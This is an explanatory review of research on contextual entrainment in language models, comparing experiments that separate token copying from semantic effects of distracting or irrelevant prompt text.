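# Telling Semantic Filtering from Token Copying in Language Models by Their Behaviour

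## How a language model reuses words from its prompt

A large language model is a program that continues a prompt, which is text given to it by a user or another program. It computes a probability for every word that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats these steps to produce an answer. Words already in the prompt tend to become more probable, even when they are irrelevant to the question. Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) named this effect contextual entrainment in *Llama See, Llama Do*.

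Some researchers infer from a model's outputs that one process repeats words from the prompt regardless of their meaning, and another suppresses words whose meaning doesn't fit. The inference is attractive because anyone who can run a model can collect the evidence, but drawing it without examining the computation that produced the outputs is risky.

### Tokens, logits and probabilities

Models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common word is often a single token, while a rarer one takes several. In one model that Niu and colleagues tested, the name of Nigeria's capital, Abuja, starts with the token "Abu", so they scored "Abu" as the correct answer.

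For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a raw score, the logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

```
p(t) = exp(logit of t) / sum of exp(logit of w) over all tokens w
```

Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give a toy example in *Speech and Language Processing* with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and -0.5. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

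Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to all four logits would leave every probability unchanged. The gap between two logits equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. A gap of 0.3 therefore makes "all" about 1.35 times as probable as "the", and a gap of 5 would make it about 150 times as probable.

Researchers often work with the natural logarithm of a probability, called the log-probability, because it keeps very small values readable. A token that rises from one chance in 100,000 to one in 1,000 gains 4.6 on this scale, yet someone reading the model's answers would almost never see it. Generated text shows only which token was chosen, so most researchers who study entrainment examine the scores.

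### One query with three beginnings

An experimenter can give a language model an unfinished sentence, the query, either alone or with other text, the context, in front of it. If the query is "The capital of Germany is", the correct answer, "Berlin", is the gold token. *Better and Worse with Scale* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) uses the single word "Telescope." as one context and the sentence "The capital of France is Paris." as another. Each context introduces a wrong candidate, or distractor, which is "Telescope" in the first and "Paris" in the second.

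Contextual entrainment is the distractor's score with the context minus its score without it:

```
entrainment of t = logit(t | context, query) - logit(t | query)
```

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, make the same comparison with log-probabilities instead of logits. The two versions can give different figures because a log-probability also depends on how the context changed the logits of every other token in the vocabulary. The margin, the gold token's score minus the distractor's in the same prompt, is the same either way.

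The table gives measured averages over many questions of this kind for the largest Cerebras-GPT model, which has 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). It is an open model from 2023 and far smaller than the systems in use in December 2026. Each cell shows the value without the context, then the value with it.

| Context | Distractor's logit | Gold token's logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
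| A random word, such as "Telescope." | -2.27 → -0.30 | 8.15 → 7.94 | 10.42 → 8.24 |
| A related fact, such as "The capital of France is Paris." | 3.52 → 7.42 | 8.45 → 11.79 | 4.93 → 4.37 |

Both distractors rise, the random word by 1.97 and the related one by 3.90. The sentence about France also raises the correct answer by 3.34, so the margin hardly moves. The random word doesn't raise the correct answer, whose lead shrinks by 2.18. Entrainment alone would therefore make the sentence about France look like the more harmful context. Even with the random word, the correct answer is favoured by roughly 3,800 to 1, so the model would practically never answer "Telescope". How far a word rises, how much of its lead the correct answer loses and whether the answer changes are separate questions, and a study can report only one of them.

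### Three ways an earlier word can matter

The simplest possibility is that the model favours any token already in its prompt. "Telescope" would then become more likely just because it appears there, without the model using any information about capitals or Germany.

In induction, if A was followed by B earlier in the text, B becomes more likely when A appears again. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, give the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", after which induction favours "sat on the mat". The rule works for any A and B, including random tokens, so it doesn't depend on meaning either. Induction does require A to appear again, whereas Niu and colleagues stress that an entrained token needs no repeated prefix.

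Third, the model may use what the context says. A passage can state the answer outright, but it can also help by showing what kind of answer is expected. In one of Niu and colleagues' examples, the query "In Argentina, people speak the language of" led a model towards "love" and "football". Adding a sentence before the query saying that Russian is the primary language of Russia moved the model towards "Spanish". The added sentence doesn't contain the answer and would be irrelevant under most definitions.

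The running example shows how hard it is to tell these apart. "Telescope." is a fairly clean test of plain repetition, because no text comes before the word that could recur and trigger induction. In the sentence about France, repetition favours "Paris" because the model has already seen that token, and induction favours it because it followed "is" and the query also ends in "is". The content of the sentence shows that a capital city should come next, which also favours "Paris" a little but favours "Berlin" much more.

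Olsson and colleagues suggest that models also perform a "fuzzy" induction, in which A and B need only resemble their earlier counterparts. "The capital of Germany" resembles "the capital of France", and the matching counterpart of "Paris" is "Berlin". In theory, then, the context "The capital of France is Paris" leads literal induction to the wrong answer for Germany and fuzzy induction to the right one.

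### A measured effect and two proposed causes

Niu and colleagues state that the term "contextual entrainment" describes only patterns measured in a model's output, not their cause. Mechanical copying and semantic filtering are hypotheses about that cause.

The mechanical copying hypothesis is that something in the model raises the probability of an earlier token regardless of its meaning or relevance. Literal induction and plain repetition would both fit this description, so the hypothesis may cover more than one mechanism. Kukreja and colleagues describe the boost that any seen token gets as consistent with induction circuits. That explanation fits "Paris" better than "Telescope", because the prompt contains no pattern for "Telescope" to complete.

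Semantic filtering is the proposal that a model suppresses an earlier token because its meaning makes it unsuitable as an answer. Kukreja and colleagues describe it as suppression of material that conflicts with stored knowledge. But the sentence about France is true, so a filter that caught only falsehoods would let "Paris" through. To block it, the filter would have to detect that Paris is the wrong city for Germany.

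A logit doesn't show copying and filtering separately, so the rise of 3.90 for related distractors is a net figure. It could come from 3.90 of copying with no filtering, from 6 of copying offset by 2.1 of filtering, or from a single process that boosts each earlier token according to how well it fits. One measurement isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, and the experiments are designed mainly to find comparisons that might be.

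Niu and colleagues call entrainment "mechanistic" in the sense that it happens regardless of meaning. This can be confusing because elsewhere in the field the word usually refers to a model's internals. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, count four uses of the word, the narrowest of which requires a causal claim. The term "mechanical copying" at least distinguishes blind repetition from an internal mechanism.

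### What counts as behavioural evidence

In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define behavioural study as work on pairs of inputs and outputs that treats the model as a black box. Behavioural evidence includes generated text, token probabilities, and comparisons of those probabilities across prompts, model sizes or checkpoints (copies of one model saved at different points in training). In *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) also classify experiments that manipulate a model's inputs, during or after training, as behavioural.

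This definition excludes reading or changing the model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers it computes before producing an output. It also excludes switching off a component to see what stops working. Logits are a borderline case, but they are the model's final scores, and an experimenter can use them without knowing how the model computed them.

Behavioural experiments can still provide evidence about mechanisms. Hagendorff and colleagues want to borrow a form of reasoning from psychology, in which a system with property X should show behaviour Y and a system without it should show behaviour Z. This inference depends on a control that rules out other causes of Y. In the running example, "Telescope." is that control. If an experimenter had tried only the sentence about France, the rise of "Paris" could have come entirely from the model's use of the sentence's meaning.

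Asking a model for its judgements is a poor substitute for measuring the probabilities it assigns. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) compared models' prompted judgements about language with the probabilities the same models assign, and the prompted judgements were worse. They also point out that closed commercial systems limit access to those probabilities. This is one reason the entrainment literature relies so heavily on small open models, and why its results may not carry over to the large systems most people now use.

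### Four claims of rising strength

Papers on this subject can slide from one claim to a stronger one within a paragraph. There are at least four to keep apart:

1. The context has an influence. Comparing the same query with and without the context is enough to show this.
2. Two influences respond differently. Some factor, such as the size of the model, changes the effect of "Telescope." in one direction and the effect of the sentence about France in another, or changes one and leaves the other alone.
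3. Two functions exist. The model does two jobs, repeating earlier tokens and holding back unsuitable ones, and the different responses come from those two jobs.
4. Two internal mechanisms exist. Separate computations inside the model do the two jobs, so that in principle one could fail or be switched off while the other carried on.

It is easy to overlook that one mechanism can perform two functions. A dimmer switch, for example, brightens and darkens a room with the same part. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated the problem a system solves from the process by which it solves it, and both of these from the physical parts that carry out the process. In this scheme, a claim about two functions concerns the problem, while a claim about two mechanisms concerns the process and the parts.

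Kukreja and colleagues make more than one of these claims in the same paper. Their main result is that the effects of the two kinds of context move in opposite directions as models grow, which supports the claim of different responses. Their abstract makes a claim about functions, calling filtering and copying "functionally distinct behaviors", and they later write of a "dual-mechanism interpretation". Their limitations section says they did no mechanistic analysis and leaves open whether the two behaviours come from distinct circuits. That last statement is the accurate one, because evidence about circuits has to come from inside the model. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) gathered such evidence in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* by disabling attention heads to separate verbatim copying from the copying of word meanings.

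### Why it matters for retrieved documents

Many applications answer questions by searching a collection of documents and pasting the best matches into the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Each passage adds hundreds of tokens that could act as distractors. *MUDDLE* (2026) notes, in a review of earlier work, that searches rarely return only relevant passages, and that irrelevant ones lower the quality of answers by an amount that depends on how they relate to the query, though some off-topic documents improve answers.

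Context can worsen a model's answers even when the model copies nothing from it. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) describes a model instructed to answer only from the context. Given three true but off-topic passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs, although it could answer many such questions with no context. The passages caused these refusals because of the instruction, so a developer who blamed entrainment would try to fix the wrong problem.

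A developer's options depend on which of the four claims holds for the model. If context merely influences the output, it makes sense to test the system on the documents it will process in use. If the effects of irrelevant words and false statements change differently with model size, a larger model may handle one better and the other worse, and removing off-topic passages and catching false ones become separate tasks. Kukreja and colleagues draw roughly this lesson, though from models of at most 13 billion parameters. If filtering is a separate function, training could aim to strengthen it, but copying might not weaken as a result.

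Fixing distraction inside the model depends on the claim about mechanisms. Niu and colleagues raise the possibility of reducing distraction by monitoring or modifying a model's internals while it works with retrieved text. Modifying them is safe only if the parts that do the copying are used mainly for that. If the same parts also let the model take a correct answer from a good document, switching them off would remove the benefit of retrieval along with the distraction.

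## Experiments that add a misleading or irrelevant word to the prompt

### Mispriming in BERT

Researchers were adding stray words to prompts years before the term "contextual entrainment" existed. They took the idea from priming in psychology, where one stimulus influences the response to the next. Someone who has just seen the word "dog" is more likely to say "wolf" when asked to name an animal. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, used priming to test factual knowledge. They put a wrong answer and a question mark before an unfinished statement, as in "Talk? Birds can ___", and called the added word a misprime. They tested BERT-large, which fills in a blank instead of continuing a text.

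The test includes only questions that BERT-large answered correctly without a misprime, so every error with a misprime was a change from a correct answer. The table shows the four versions of the test and the losses on the largest set of questions, which covers 7,034 facts.

| Misprime | Example | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| A random word | "Dinosaurs? Munich is located in ___" | 22.1% |
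| The right answer to another question of the same kind | "Somalia? Munich is located in ___" | 48.3% |
| A wrong answer that BERT already ranked highly | "Prussia? Munich is located in ___" | 59.9% |
| A highly ranked wrong answer, then 20 short neutral sentences | "Prussia?", remarks such as "Good to know.", then the question | 41.2% |

Kassner and Schütze concluded that the mere presence of a misprime doesn't confuse the model, because random words did much less harm than plausible rivals. This understates the effect of random words, which made BERT lose more than a fifth of its correct answers. Their measure also registers a misprime only when the right answer loses first place, so it can miss large changes in probability. In one of their examples, adding "Talk?" before "Birds can ___" raised the probability of "talk" about 13-fold, and it overtook "fly". In another, adding "Pigeon?"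 before "A beagle is a type of ___" raised the probability of "pigeon" about 15-fold, but "dog" stayed just ahead. Only the first answer changed, because "talk" had started at a tenth of the probability of "fly", while "pigeon" had started at less than a fiftieth of that of "dog". Plausible rivals could therefore do more damage than random words even if the model boosted all of them equally.

In another early test, *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming* (2020) compared "airplane." with "table." in front of "I want to become a ___" and measured the probability of "pilot". Because "pilot" isn't in the prompt, any advantage for "airplane." has to come from its association with "pilot" rather than from copying. According to a summary in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022), a related word helped BERT only when the sentence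 left the answer open, and lowered the probability of the correct word when the sentence narrowed the answer down.

### Four kinds of context

Niu and colleagues measured scores rather than counting changed answers. They took their facts from the LRE dataset, which has more than 10,000 facts in 47 relations. Each fact has three parts, such as Canada, Ottawa and the relation "capital". They kept 15 relations, dropping those that were too obscure for some of the models, such as the archenemies of superheroes, and others that didn't suit a study of distraction. They used templates to turn each fact into a complete statement for the context or an unfinished one for the query.

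Each query then follows one of four kinds of context. In these examples the query is "What color are mangoes on the inside? They are" and the gold token is "orange".

| Context | How Niu and colleagues made it | Example | Distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related | A true fact from the same relation about another subject | "On the inside, bananas are white." | white |
| Irrelevant | A true fact from a relation with no subjects or answers in common | "The capital of Canada is Ottawa." | Ottawa |
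| Random | One token drawn from a corpus of American English | "Promotion" | Promotion |
| Counterfactual | A related statement with a wrong answer from the same relation | "On the inside, bananas are green." | green |

For counterfactual contexts they also scored "white", the true answer for bananas, which the prompt doesn't contain.

They compared the scores of the gold token and the distractor with and without the context in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models from Meta, the largest with 13 billion parameters. A paired t-test, which checks whether the average before-and-after difference is distinguishable from zero, gave p-values below 0.0001 for the shifts. These p-values are weaker evidence than they look, because the prompts reuse the same facts (the capitals relation has only 24 countries) and so aren't independent observations. The consistency of the effect is more persuasive. In Llama-3.1-8B,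 the distractor's average logit rose by between 0.58 and 6.55 in every relation, whether the context was related, irrelevant or random.

### What happened to the wrong word and the right one

These are the averages for Llama-3.1-8B across all relations, without the context and then with it.

| Context | Distractor's logit | Distractor's probability | Gold token's logit | Gold token's probability |
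|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related | 8.94 → 13.02 | 0.5% → 3% | 16.72 → 17.47 | 39% → 47% |
| Irrelevant | 3.05 → 7.96 | 0.008% → 0.25% | 16.68 → 15.45 | 38% → 35% |
| Random | 3.19 → 7.19 | 0.03% → 0.35% | 16.69 → 15.52 | 38% → 34% |

Niu and colleagues summarise the effect on distractors as a 10- to 100-fold rise in probability. Across the five models, that range fits the irrelevant and random contexts, but the probability of related distractors rose only four- to sevenfold because they started out much more probable. Even after a hundredfold rise, a random word's average probability stayed below 1%.

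The effect on the gold token was less uniform. Related contexts raised its average logit in all five models, which is why Niu and colleagues describe "distracting" context as sometimes beneficial when it is relevant. But relevance may not fully explain the increase. On questions about which language people speak in a country, a related fact raised the gold token's probability in Llama-3.1-8B from 23% to 56%. An irrelevant fact raised it by as much, while a random word lowered it. The queries in this relation are ambiguous, as the Argentina example showed, and perhaps any plain statement of fact signals that a fact should follow. On questions about which continent a landmark is on, however, related facts lowered the gold token's probability from 36% to 28%.

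Irrelevant and random contexts mostly lowered the gold token's logit, which entrainment doesn't explain. Raising a distractor's logit lowers the probability of every other token through the softmax, but it doesn't change their logits. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) make this point in *The Intrusion Pathway* with the query about Germany's capital. "Computers are useful." lowered the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1, and a longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3, although neither mentions a city. The single word "Calculator." lowered it by only 0.2. An irrelevant sentence therefore has at least two effects, raising the logits of its own words and lowering the logit of the right answer.

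False statements had the largest effect on the distractor. Niu and colleagues put either "Japan is in Asia" or "Japan is in Africa" before a query about where Greece is. "Africa" gained more from the false statement than "Asia" did from the true one, and ended up with the higher logit. The pattern was consistent across their prompts.

### "Mechanistic" yet modulated by meaning

Niu and colleagues call the effect "mechanistic" because random words become more likely after they appear in the prompt, and no linguistic or factual reason could plausibly account for that. They also conclude that meaning influences the size of the effect, because false statements have a stronger effect than true ones.

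The random-word experiments show that a word in the prompt can become more probable as an answer without any connection to the query. They are weaker evidence that the process responsible ignores meaning. A page that contains "promotion" once is far more likely than average to contain it again, so a model that learned to predict such pages could raise the probability of "Promotion" because the word suggests what the text is about. In that case, related words like "salary" should also become more probable, whereas copying that ignores meaning should raise only the word itself. Niu and colleagues didn't score related words after random contexts, so their data fit both explanations.

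Comparing true and false statements has a different weakness, because false statements are usually also surprising. "Africa" is an improbable word after "Japan is in", and a model can detect this from word statistics without representing truth. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) found that less expected example sentences had more influence on the sentence structure that a model favoured next. That result concerns grammar, not facts, but it makes surprise a serious alternative explanation to falsity. One way to separate the two would be to use true but obscure statements.

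The size of the boost also doesn't consistently track relatedness. Kukreja and colleagues cite Niu and colleagues as finding that related and counterfactual contexts produce stronger entrainment than irrelevant and random ones. For related contexts, the published averages support this only on some scales. Related distractors gained the most percentage points of probability in all five models, but in logits they gained less than irrelevant ones in four of the five. In Llama-3.1-8B, the logits rose by similar amounts, 4.08 for related, 4.92 for irrelevant and 4.01 for random distractors. The evidence that meaning modulates the boost therefore comes mainly from the difference between true and false statements.

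### From words to sentences

People who use language models read sentences, and a small boost to each word could add up over a sentence. Liu and Chu measured this by asking how much more probable a whole context sentence becomes as a response once it has appeared in the prompt:

```
entrainment of sentence c = average over the tokens of c of
    log p(token | context, query, earlier tokens of c)
  - log p(token | query, earlier tokens of c)
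```

If the context is "Paris is part of France." and the query is "Which country is Tokyo in?", they feed the model the sentence about Paris one token at a time and record each token's log-probability. They repeat this without the context and average the differences. When they apply the same formula to any other response, such as the correct answer, they call the result distraction. The term is neutral here, since the value can be positive or negative.

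The main test used six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. A base model has only learned to predict text, while an instruction-tuned one has had further training to follow requests. On LRE facts, log-probability rose by an average of 2.02 per token, which makes each token about 7.5 times as probable. At that rate, a six-token sentence becomes roughly 180,000 times as probable.

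The size of that number doesn't make it better evidence for plain repetition, because by the time the model reaches "France", it has already received "Paris is part of" for the second time, which is the trigger that induction needs. Liu and Chu derive the sentence effect from token-level entrainment alone, but every token after the first can also benefit from induction. Sentences that hadn't appeared in the prompt also became more probable. A true statement raised the probability of the matching false one and vice versa, and the gain could exceed that of the correct answer. Much of this could come from shared wording, since "Paris is part of France." and "Tokyo is part of France." differ in only one word.

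Liu and Chu also tested whether the effect extends beyond facts. They used 135 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's opinions, and paired each with one supporting and one opposing statement. As context, they gave the model a statement about a different question from the one they asked, such as an opinion on immigrant neighbours before "How important is family in your life?" They classified the model's answer by whether it more closely resembled the supporting or the opposing statement for the question asked.

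Averaged over the six models, answers that were supportive without a context stayed supportive 82.1% of the time after a supporting statement and 73.4% after an opposing one. Opposing answers were less stable, staying opposed 63.6% of the time after an opposing statement and 54.9% after a supporting one. Copying words about immigrants wouldn't by itself change an opinion about family, so something broader than token copying is probably involved, such as a carry-over of tone.

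### Accuracy in free generation

Liu and Chu also let the models write their own answers to the LRE questions and checked whether each contained the correct answer. The factual context was a true statement about another subject. The counterfactual context was a false statement about the subject of the question, such as "Tokyo is part of France."

| Model | No context | Factual statement | Counterfactual statement |
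|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, base | 57.0% | 7.6% | 29.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 80.8% | 74.3% | 69.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 79.4% | 44.7% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 79.2% | 73.0% | 55.3% |
| Mistral-7B, base | 67.4% | 54.4% | 38.1% |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 80.8% | 81.4% | 64.6% |

Counterfactual statements lowered accuracy more than true statements did in five of the six models. The exception was the base version of Gemma, whose accuracy fell almost to zero after a true statement. These figures include only the number of wrong answers, not the answers themselves, so we can't tell from them how many were copies of the distractor.

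Liu and Chu also gave each model its own earlier answer as the context. A model that simply copied that answer would have kept its accuracy. Most models came close, but the instruction-tuned Gemma fell from 80.8% to 53.2%, a loss that faithful copying can't explain.

Instruction tuning made the answers much more robust. After a true statement about another subject, the base models lost 32 percentage points on average and the tuned models only 4. After a false statement about the queried subject, they lost 38 and 17 points respectively. On the opinion questions, tuning made answers more consistent in Llama and Mistral but less consistent in Gemma.

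Tuning hardly changed entrainment itself. The average rise for context sentences went from 2.42 to 2.32 in Gemma, from 2.11 to 2.14 in Llama and from 1.67 to 1.48 in Mistral. Similarly, in the single-word results of Niu and colleagues, a random distractor gained 4.01 in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 4.33 in the instruction-tuned version. Tuned models still boost words that appeared in the prompt, but they more often give the right answer anyway. This doesn't establish semantic filtering, because a stronger preference for the correct answer or a better grasp of the question format would produce the same pattern.

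More targeted training can also help. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on an 80-billion-parameter model, describes a test in which irrelevant documents cut factual scores by 30–40%. Training on question-and-answer examples with irrelevant context reduced the loss to 10%. The test measured only accuracy, so it does not show whether the training weakened entrainment or only its consequences.

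There is some evidence of how irrelevant text affects the answers of large commercial systems, but little about entrainment in them. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words, made from random letters, in front of benchmark questions. Average accuracy moved by at most 0.9 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 for GPT-5.4 on any of four benchmarks. Accuracy on individual questions changed much more. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of questions fell by 10 points for GPT-5.5 and 26 for GPT-5.4, after a correction for chance variation. Gains on other questions offset these losses. Copying can't explain the changes, because a pseudo-word is never a plausible answer. The study shows that irrelevant text can affect much stronger models, but it doesn't establish whether they raise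 the probability of words they have seen, as the smaller models do.

### Two kinds of false statement

Niu and colleagues use "counterfactual" for a false statement about a subject that the query doesn't mention. In one prompt, they state that the capital of Germany is Moscow and then ask for the capital of Nigeria. They stress that the statement and the query don't conflict. Liu and Chu use the word for a statement that contradicts the correct answer to the query. Kukreja and colleagues use it the same way, and put "The capital of Germany is Munich." before a query about Germany's capital.

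The difference matters because a contradicting statement offers an answer to the question, so a model that replies "Munich" may be relying on its source rather than failing to ignore a stray word. That could be the desired behaviour if the documents in the prompt are more recent than the model's training data. The contradicting statement also repeats the whole query, so induction can match "The capital of Germany is" exactly and copy the "Munich" that followed it. The false statement about Germany only partly matches a question about Nigeria.

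The third reason is that a contradicting statement is the obvious place to look for a filter that holds back material conflicting with the model's stored knowledge, since the model has to use the relevant fact to answer the query anyway. With a false statement about another subject, the model would have to check a fact that the query doesn't require. Niu and colleagues found that such statements boost the distractor more than true ones do, the opposite of what a general filter for falsehoods would produce. This doesn't rule out a narrower filter for words that are wrong answers to the current query.

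Niu and colleagues change the truth of the statement but keep its subject, so truth (or surprise) can explain their result, whereas Liu and Chu change both at once. In the base version of Llama, the drop to 44.7% follows a true statement about another subject, and the drop to 22.4% follows a false statement about the queried subject, so the gap could come from falsity, from the shared subject or from both. Comparing false statements about the queried subject with false statements about another subject would isolate the role of the subject, but none of these three studies includes both.

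Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, avoid the problem by using only true statements about other subjects, such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo." before a query about China. The context therefore contains no falsehood to accept or reject, but the model could still be using induction because the context and query share a sentence frame. Zheng and Shi analysed only the 1,722 of 2,280 test prompts where Llama-3.1-8B favoured the gold token without the context and the context reduced that token's margin by at least 0.5 logits. The average loss of 3.86 therefore applies only to prompts selected because the context was harmful. The share of prompts that qualified ranged from 92% for associations such as countries and capitals to 49% for attributes such as colour and shape.

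### An influence of presence

Comparing a query with and without a context shows that the added text has an influence, but not whether it raises the probability of the distractor specifically or of unlikely words in general. The results for random words are hard to explain by a general increase. In Llama-3.1-8B, the random distractor gained about 0.3 percentage points of probability on average. Only about 310 of the more than 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary could gain that much at once before the total exceeded 100%. The gain must therefore be concentrated on a small group of tokens, and the obvious explanation is that the distractor is in that group because it appeared in the prompt. Scoring "Promotion" after a different random word would test this directly, since the prompt would be just as long and odd.

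The design doesn't show what causes that influence. A process that guesses a text's topic from its words would make a random word more likely, as would blind copying, and the size of the increase doesn't show whether a filter has reduced it. Adding more distractors of the same four kinds would make the averages more precise but wouldn't separate these possibilities, because each new distractor changes both the word and the meaning. Copying depends on which words the context contains, while filtering depends on what they mean, so a more informative experiment would change a context's wording but keep its meaning.

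## Experiments that keep the meaning and change the words

### The two-by-two design

A context can share a word with an answer, a meaning, both, or neither. Suppose the query is "She keeps her savings in the" and the experimenter scores the answer "bank". The contexts in this table are illustrations, not items from a published test.

| | Context shares the answer's meaning | Context doesn't share its meaning |
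|---|---|---|
| Context shares a token with the answer | Verbatim repeat: "The bank opens at nine." Copying and use of meaning both predict that "bank" rises. | Homograph (same spelling, another meaning): "The river bank is muddy." Copying predicts a rise, use of meaning doesn't. |
| Context shares no token with the answer | Synonym or translation: "The lender opens at nine.", or the Chinese for "The bank opens at nine." Use of meaning predicts a rise, copying doesn't. | Unrelated word: "The museum opens at nine." Neither predicts a rise. |

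The unrelated context serves as the baseline, because any added sentence can shift the scores a little. The homograph's rise above that baseline estimates copying without help from meaning, and the translation's rise estimates meaning without help from copying. If the two influences simply add up in the logits, the verbatim repeat should show their sum:

```
rise above baseline (verbatim) = rise above baseline (homograph)
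                               + rise above baseline (translation)
```

If the effects of copying and meaning simply add, a rise of 2 for the homograph and 1 for the translation should give a rise of 3 for the verbatim repeat. A filter that weakens copying when the earlier word had the wrong meaning would shrink the homograph's rise, and the verbatim repeat would then gain more than the sum. A single process that boosts each earlier word according to its fit would also produce a surplus, so a surplus alone wouldn't distinguish the two. The translation is informative only if the model has learned to connect the two languages during training.

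None of the studies below uses the same queries in all four cells. Like the earlier BERT test with "airplane" and "pilot", most also rely on an association between context and answer rather than a shared meaning.

### Semantic leakage

OpenAI's GPT-4o completed "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver", although no word of that answer is in the prompt. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) called this semantic leakage, which occurs when words in the prompt influence the generated text through their associations more than they should. In other completions, a man who likes koalas had eucalyptus leaves as his favourite food, and a doctor's favourite song was "Stayin' Alive".

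They wrote 109 prompts of this kind, each containing a concept such as "yellow", and paired each with a control prompt that lacked the concept ("He works as a"). They ran both on 13 models, three from OpenAI and ten from Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, and compared the answers:

```
score of a pair = 1    if the answer with the concept is closer in meaning
                       to the concept than the control answer is
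                  0    if it is less close
                  0.5  if the two are equally close
Leak-Rate = average score, as a percentage
```

A model that ignored the concept would score about 50%. Gonen and colleagues judged closeness with three automatic methods that turn texts into lists of numbers and compare them. The models scored between 66.8% and 78.1% with one of these, BERTScore, and every model also scored well above 50% with the other two. Two people who didn't know the purpose of the study judged the answers of the largest tuned Llama 3 model. Their judgments gave it a score of 66.7%, somewhat below its automatic scores of 71% to 77%.

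The Leak-Rate counts how often answers move towards the concept, not how far. If the unaffected pairs split evenly, a rate of 75% means half the pairs leaked. Gonen and colleagues also chose concepts with strong associations, so the prompts aren't a sample of ordinary use.

Copying can produce some of the answers that count as leakage, though not "school bus driver". When GPT-4o gave "ant-covered chocolate" as the favourite food of someone who likes ants, it largely reused a word from the prompt. The metric scores such an answer as very close to the concept, so a high Leak-Rate can reflect repetition as well as association.

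Mixed-language prompts are better at ruling out repetition. Gonen and colleagues started some prompts in Hebrew or Chinese and finished them in English, so the concept and the expected answer were in different scripts. Human judges put GPT-4o's Leak-Rate between 70.6% and 78.4% across these mixed prompts and others written entirely in Hebrew or Chinese. A Hebrew word must therefore influence an English answer through something other than token copying.

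Idioms are similar to homographs, and they show a problem with the table's prediction for that cell. After a prompt in which a woman "gave him the green light" for a project, GPT-3.5 made the envelope of his invitations "bright green". Copying would explain that, since the word is the same. But after a prompt in which a woman "got cold feet" before speaking and was hurt the next day, GPT-4o had her injure her ankle. "Ankle" isn't in the prompt, and it is related only to the literal sense of "feet", not to the meaning of the idiom. The prediction for homographs assumes that a model uses only the intended sense of a word. If the other sense stays active, a rise after a homograph could come from meaning as well as from copying.

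Leakage is also relevant to whether the logit of a random word such as "Promotion" rises because the model guesses the topic. Gonen and colleagues found that related words do get into the answers, so association could explain at least part of entrainment. However, they didn't measure logits, so their results don't show how large that part is.

Instruction-tuned Llama models leaked more than their base versions, although tuning had made similar models much better at answering factual questions despite a distracting context. The results may differ because "What is the capital of Germany?" has a right answer for tuning to strengthen, while the question of what a man who likes yellow does for a living does not. Gonen and colleagues suspect that tuning rewards specific answers over generic ones, and an association is an easy way to make an answer specific.

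### Larger models and mismatched people

A model can only leak an association it has learned, so smaller models might leak less. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) tested this on four instruction-tuned models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The tests included the original 109 prompts, with closeness measured in two automatic ways.

| Parameters | Leak-Rate, BERTScore | Leak-Rate, SentenceBERT |
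|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 69% | 78% |
| 1.5 billion | 75% | 79% |
| 3 billion | 83% | 74% |
| 7 billion | 75% | 81% |

The upward trend is weak at best, and the two measures give conflicting results for the 3-billion model. On a second set of prompts about colours, Smilga traced that model's high scores mostly to literal repetition. When a prompt described a cake with "tangerine orange" icing, for example, the model made the candles "tangerine orange" too. The other sizes repeated the prompt much less often.

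The smallest model's low scores are just as easy to misread, because it avoided leaking the colour by ignoring it, not by filtering out its influence. It continued "The house was painted charcoal black. She saw a" with a tree in the yard, and did the same for emerald green, chestnut brown and coral orange houses. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote something different each time, including a "ghostly figure" for the black house.

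Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, removed repetition from the test. They gave a model a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a short story. A second copy of the model then read two stories written with different secret words and had to pick the one that matched a given secret word, so random guessing would succeed half the time. No story contained its secret word, but the second copy was right 78% of the time with stories by Claude Opus 4.6. In one of these stories, written with the secret word "lighthouse", an old man climbed a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

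The effect of size was much clearer in this test. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while one with 70 billion reached 84%. Google's Gemma 3 models went from 59% at 4 billion parameters to 83–84% at 12 and 27 billion. The three Llama models come from different releases, so they differ in more than size, but the Gemma models all belong to one generation. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models keep better track of instructions over a long text and write more varied stories, which gives a slight preference more chances to affect a choice.

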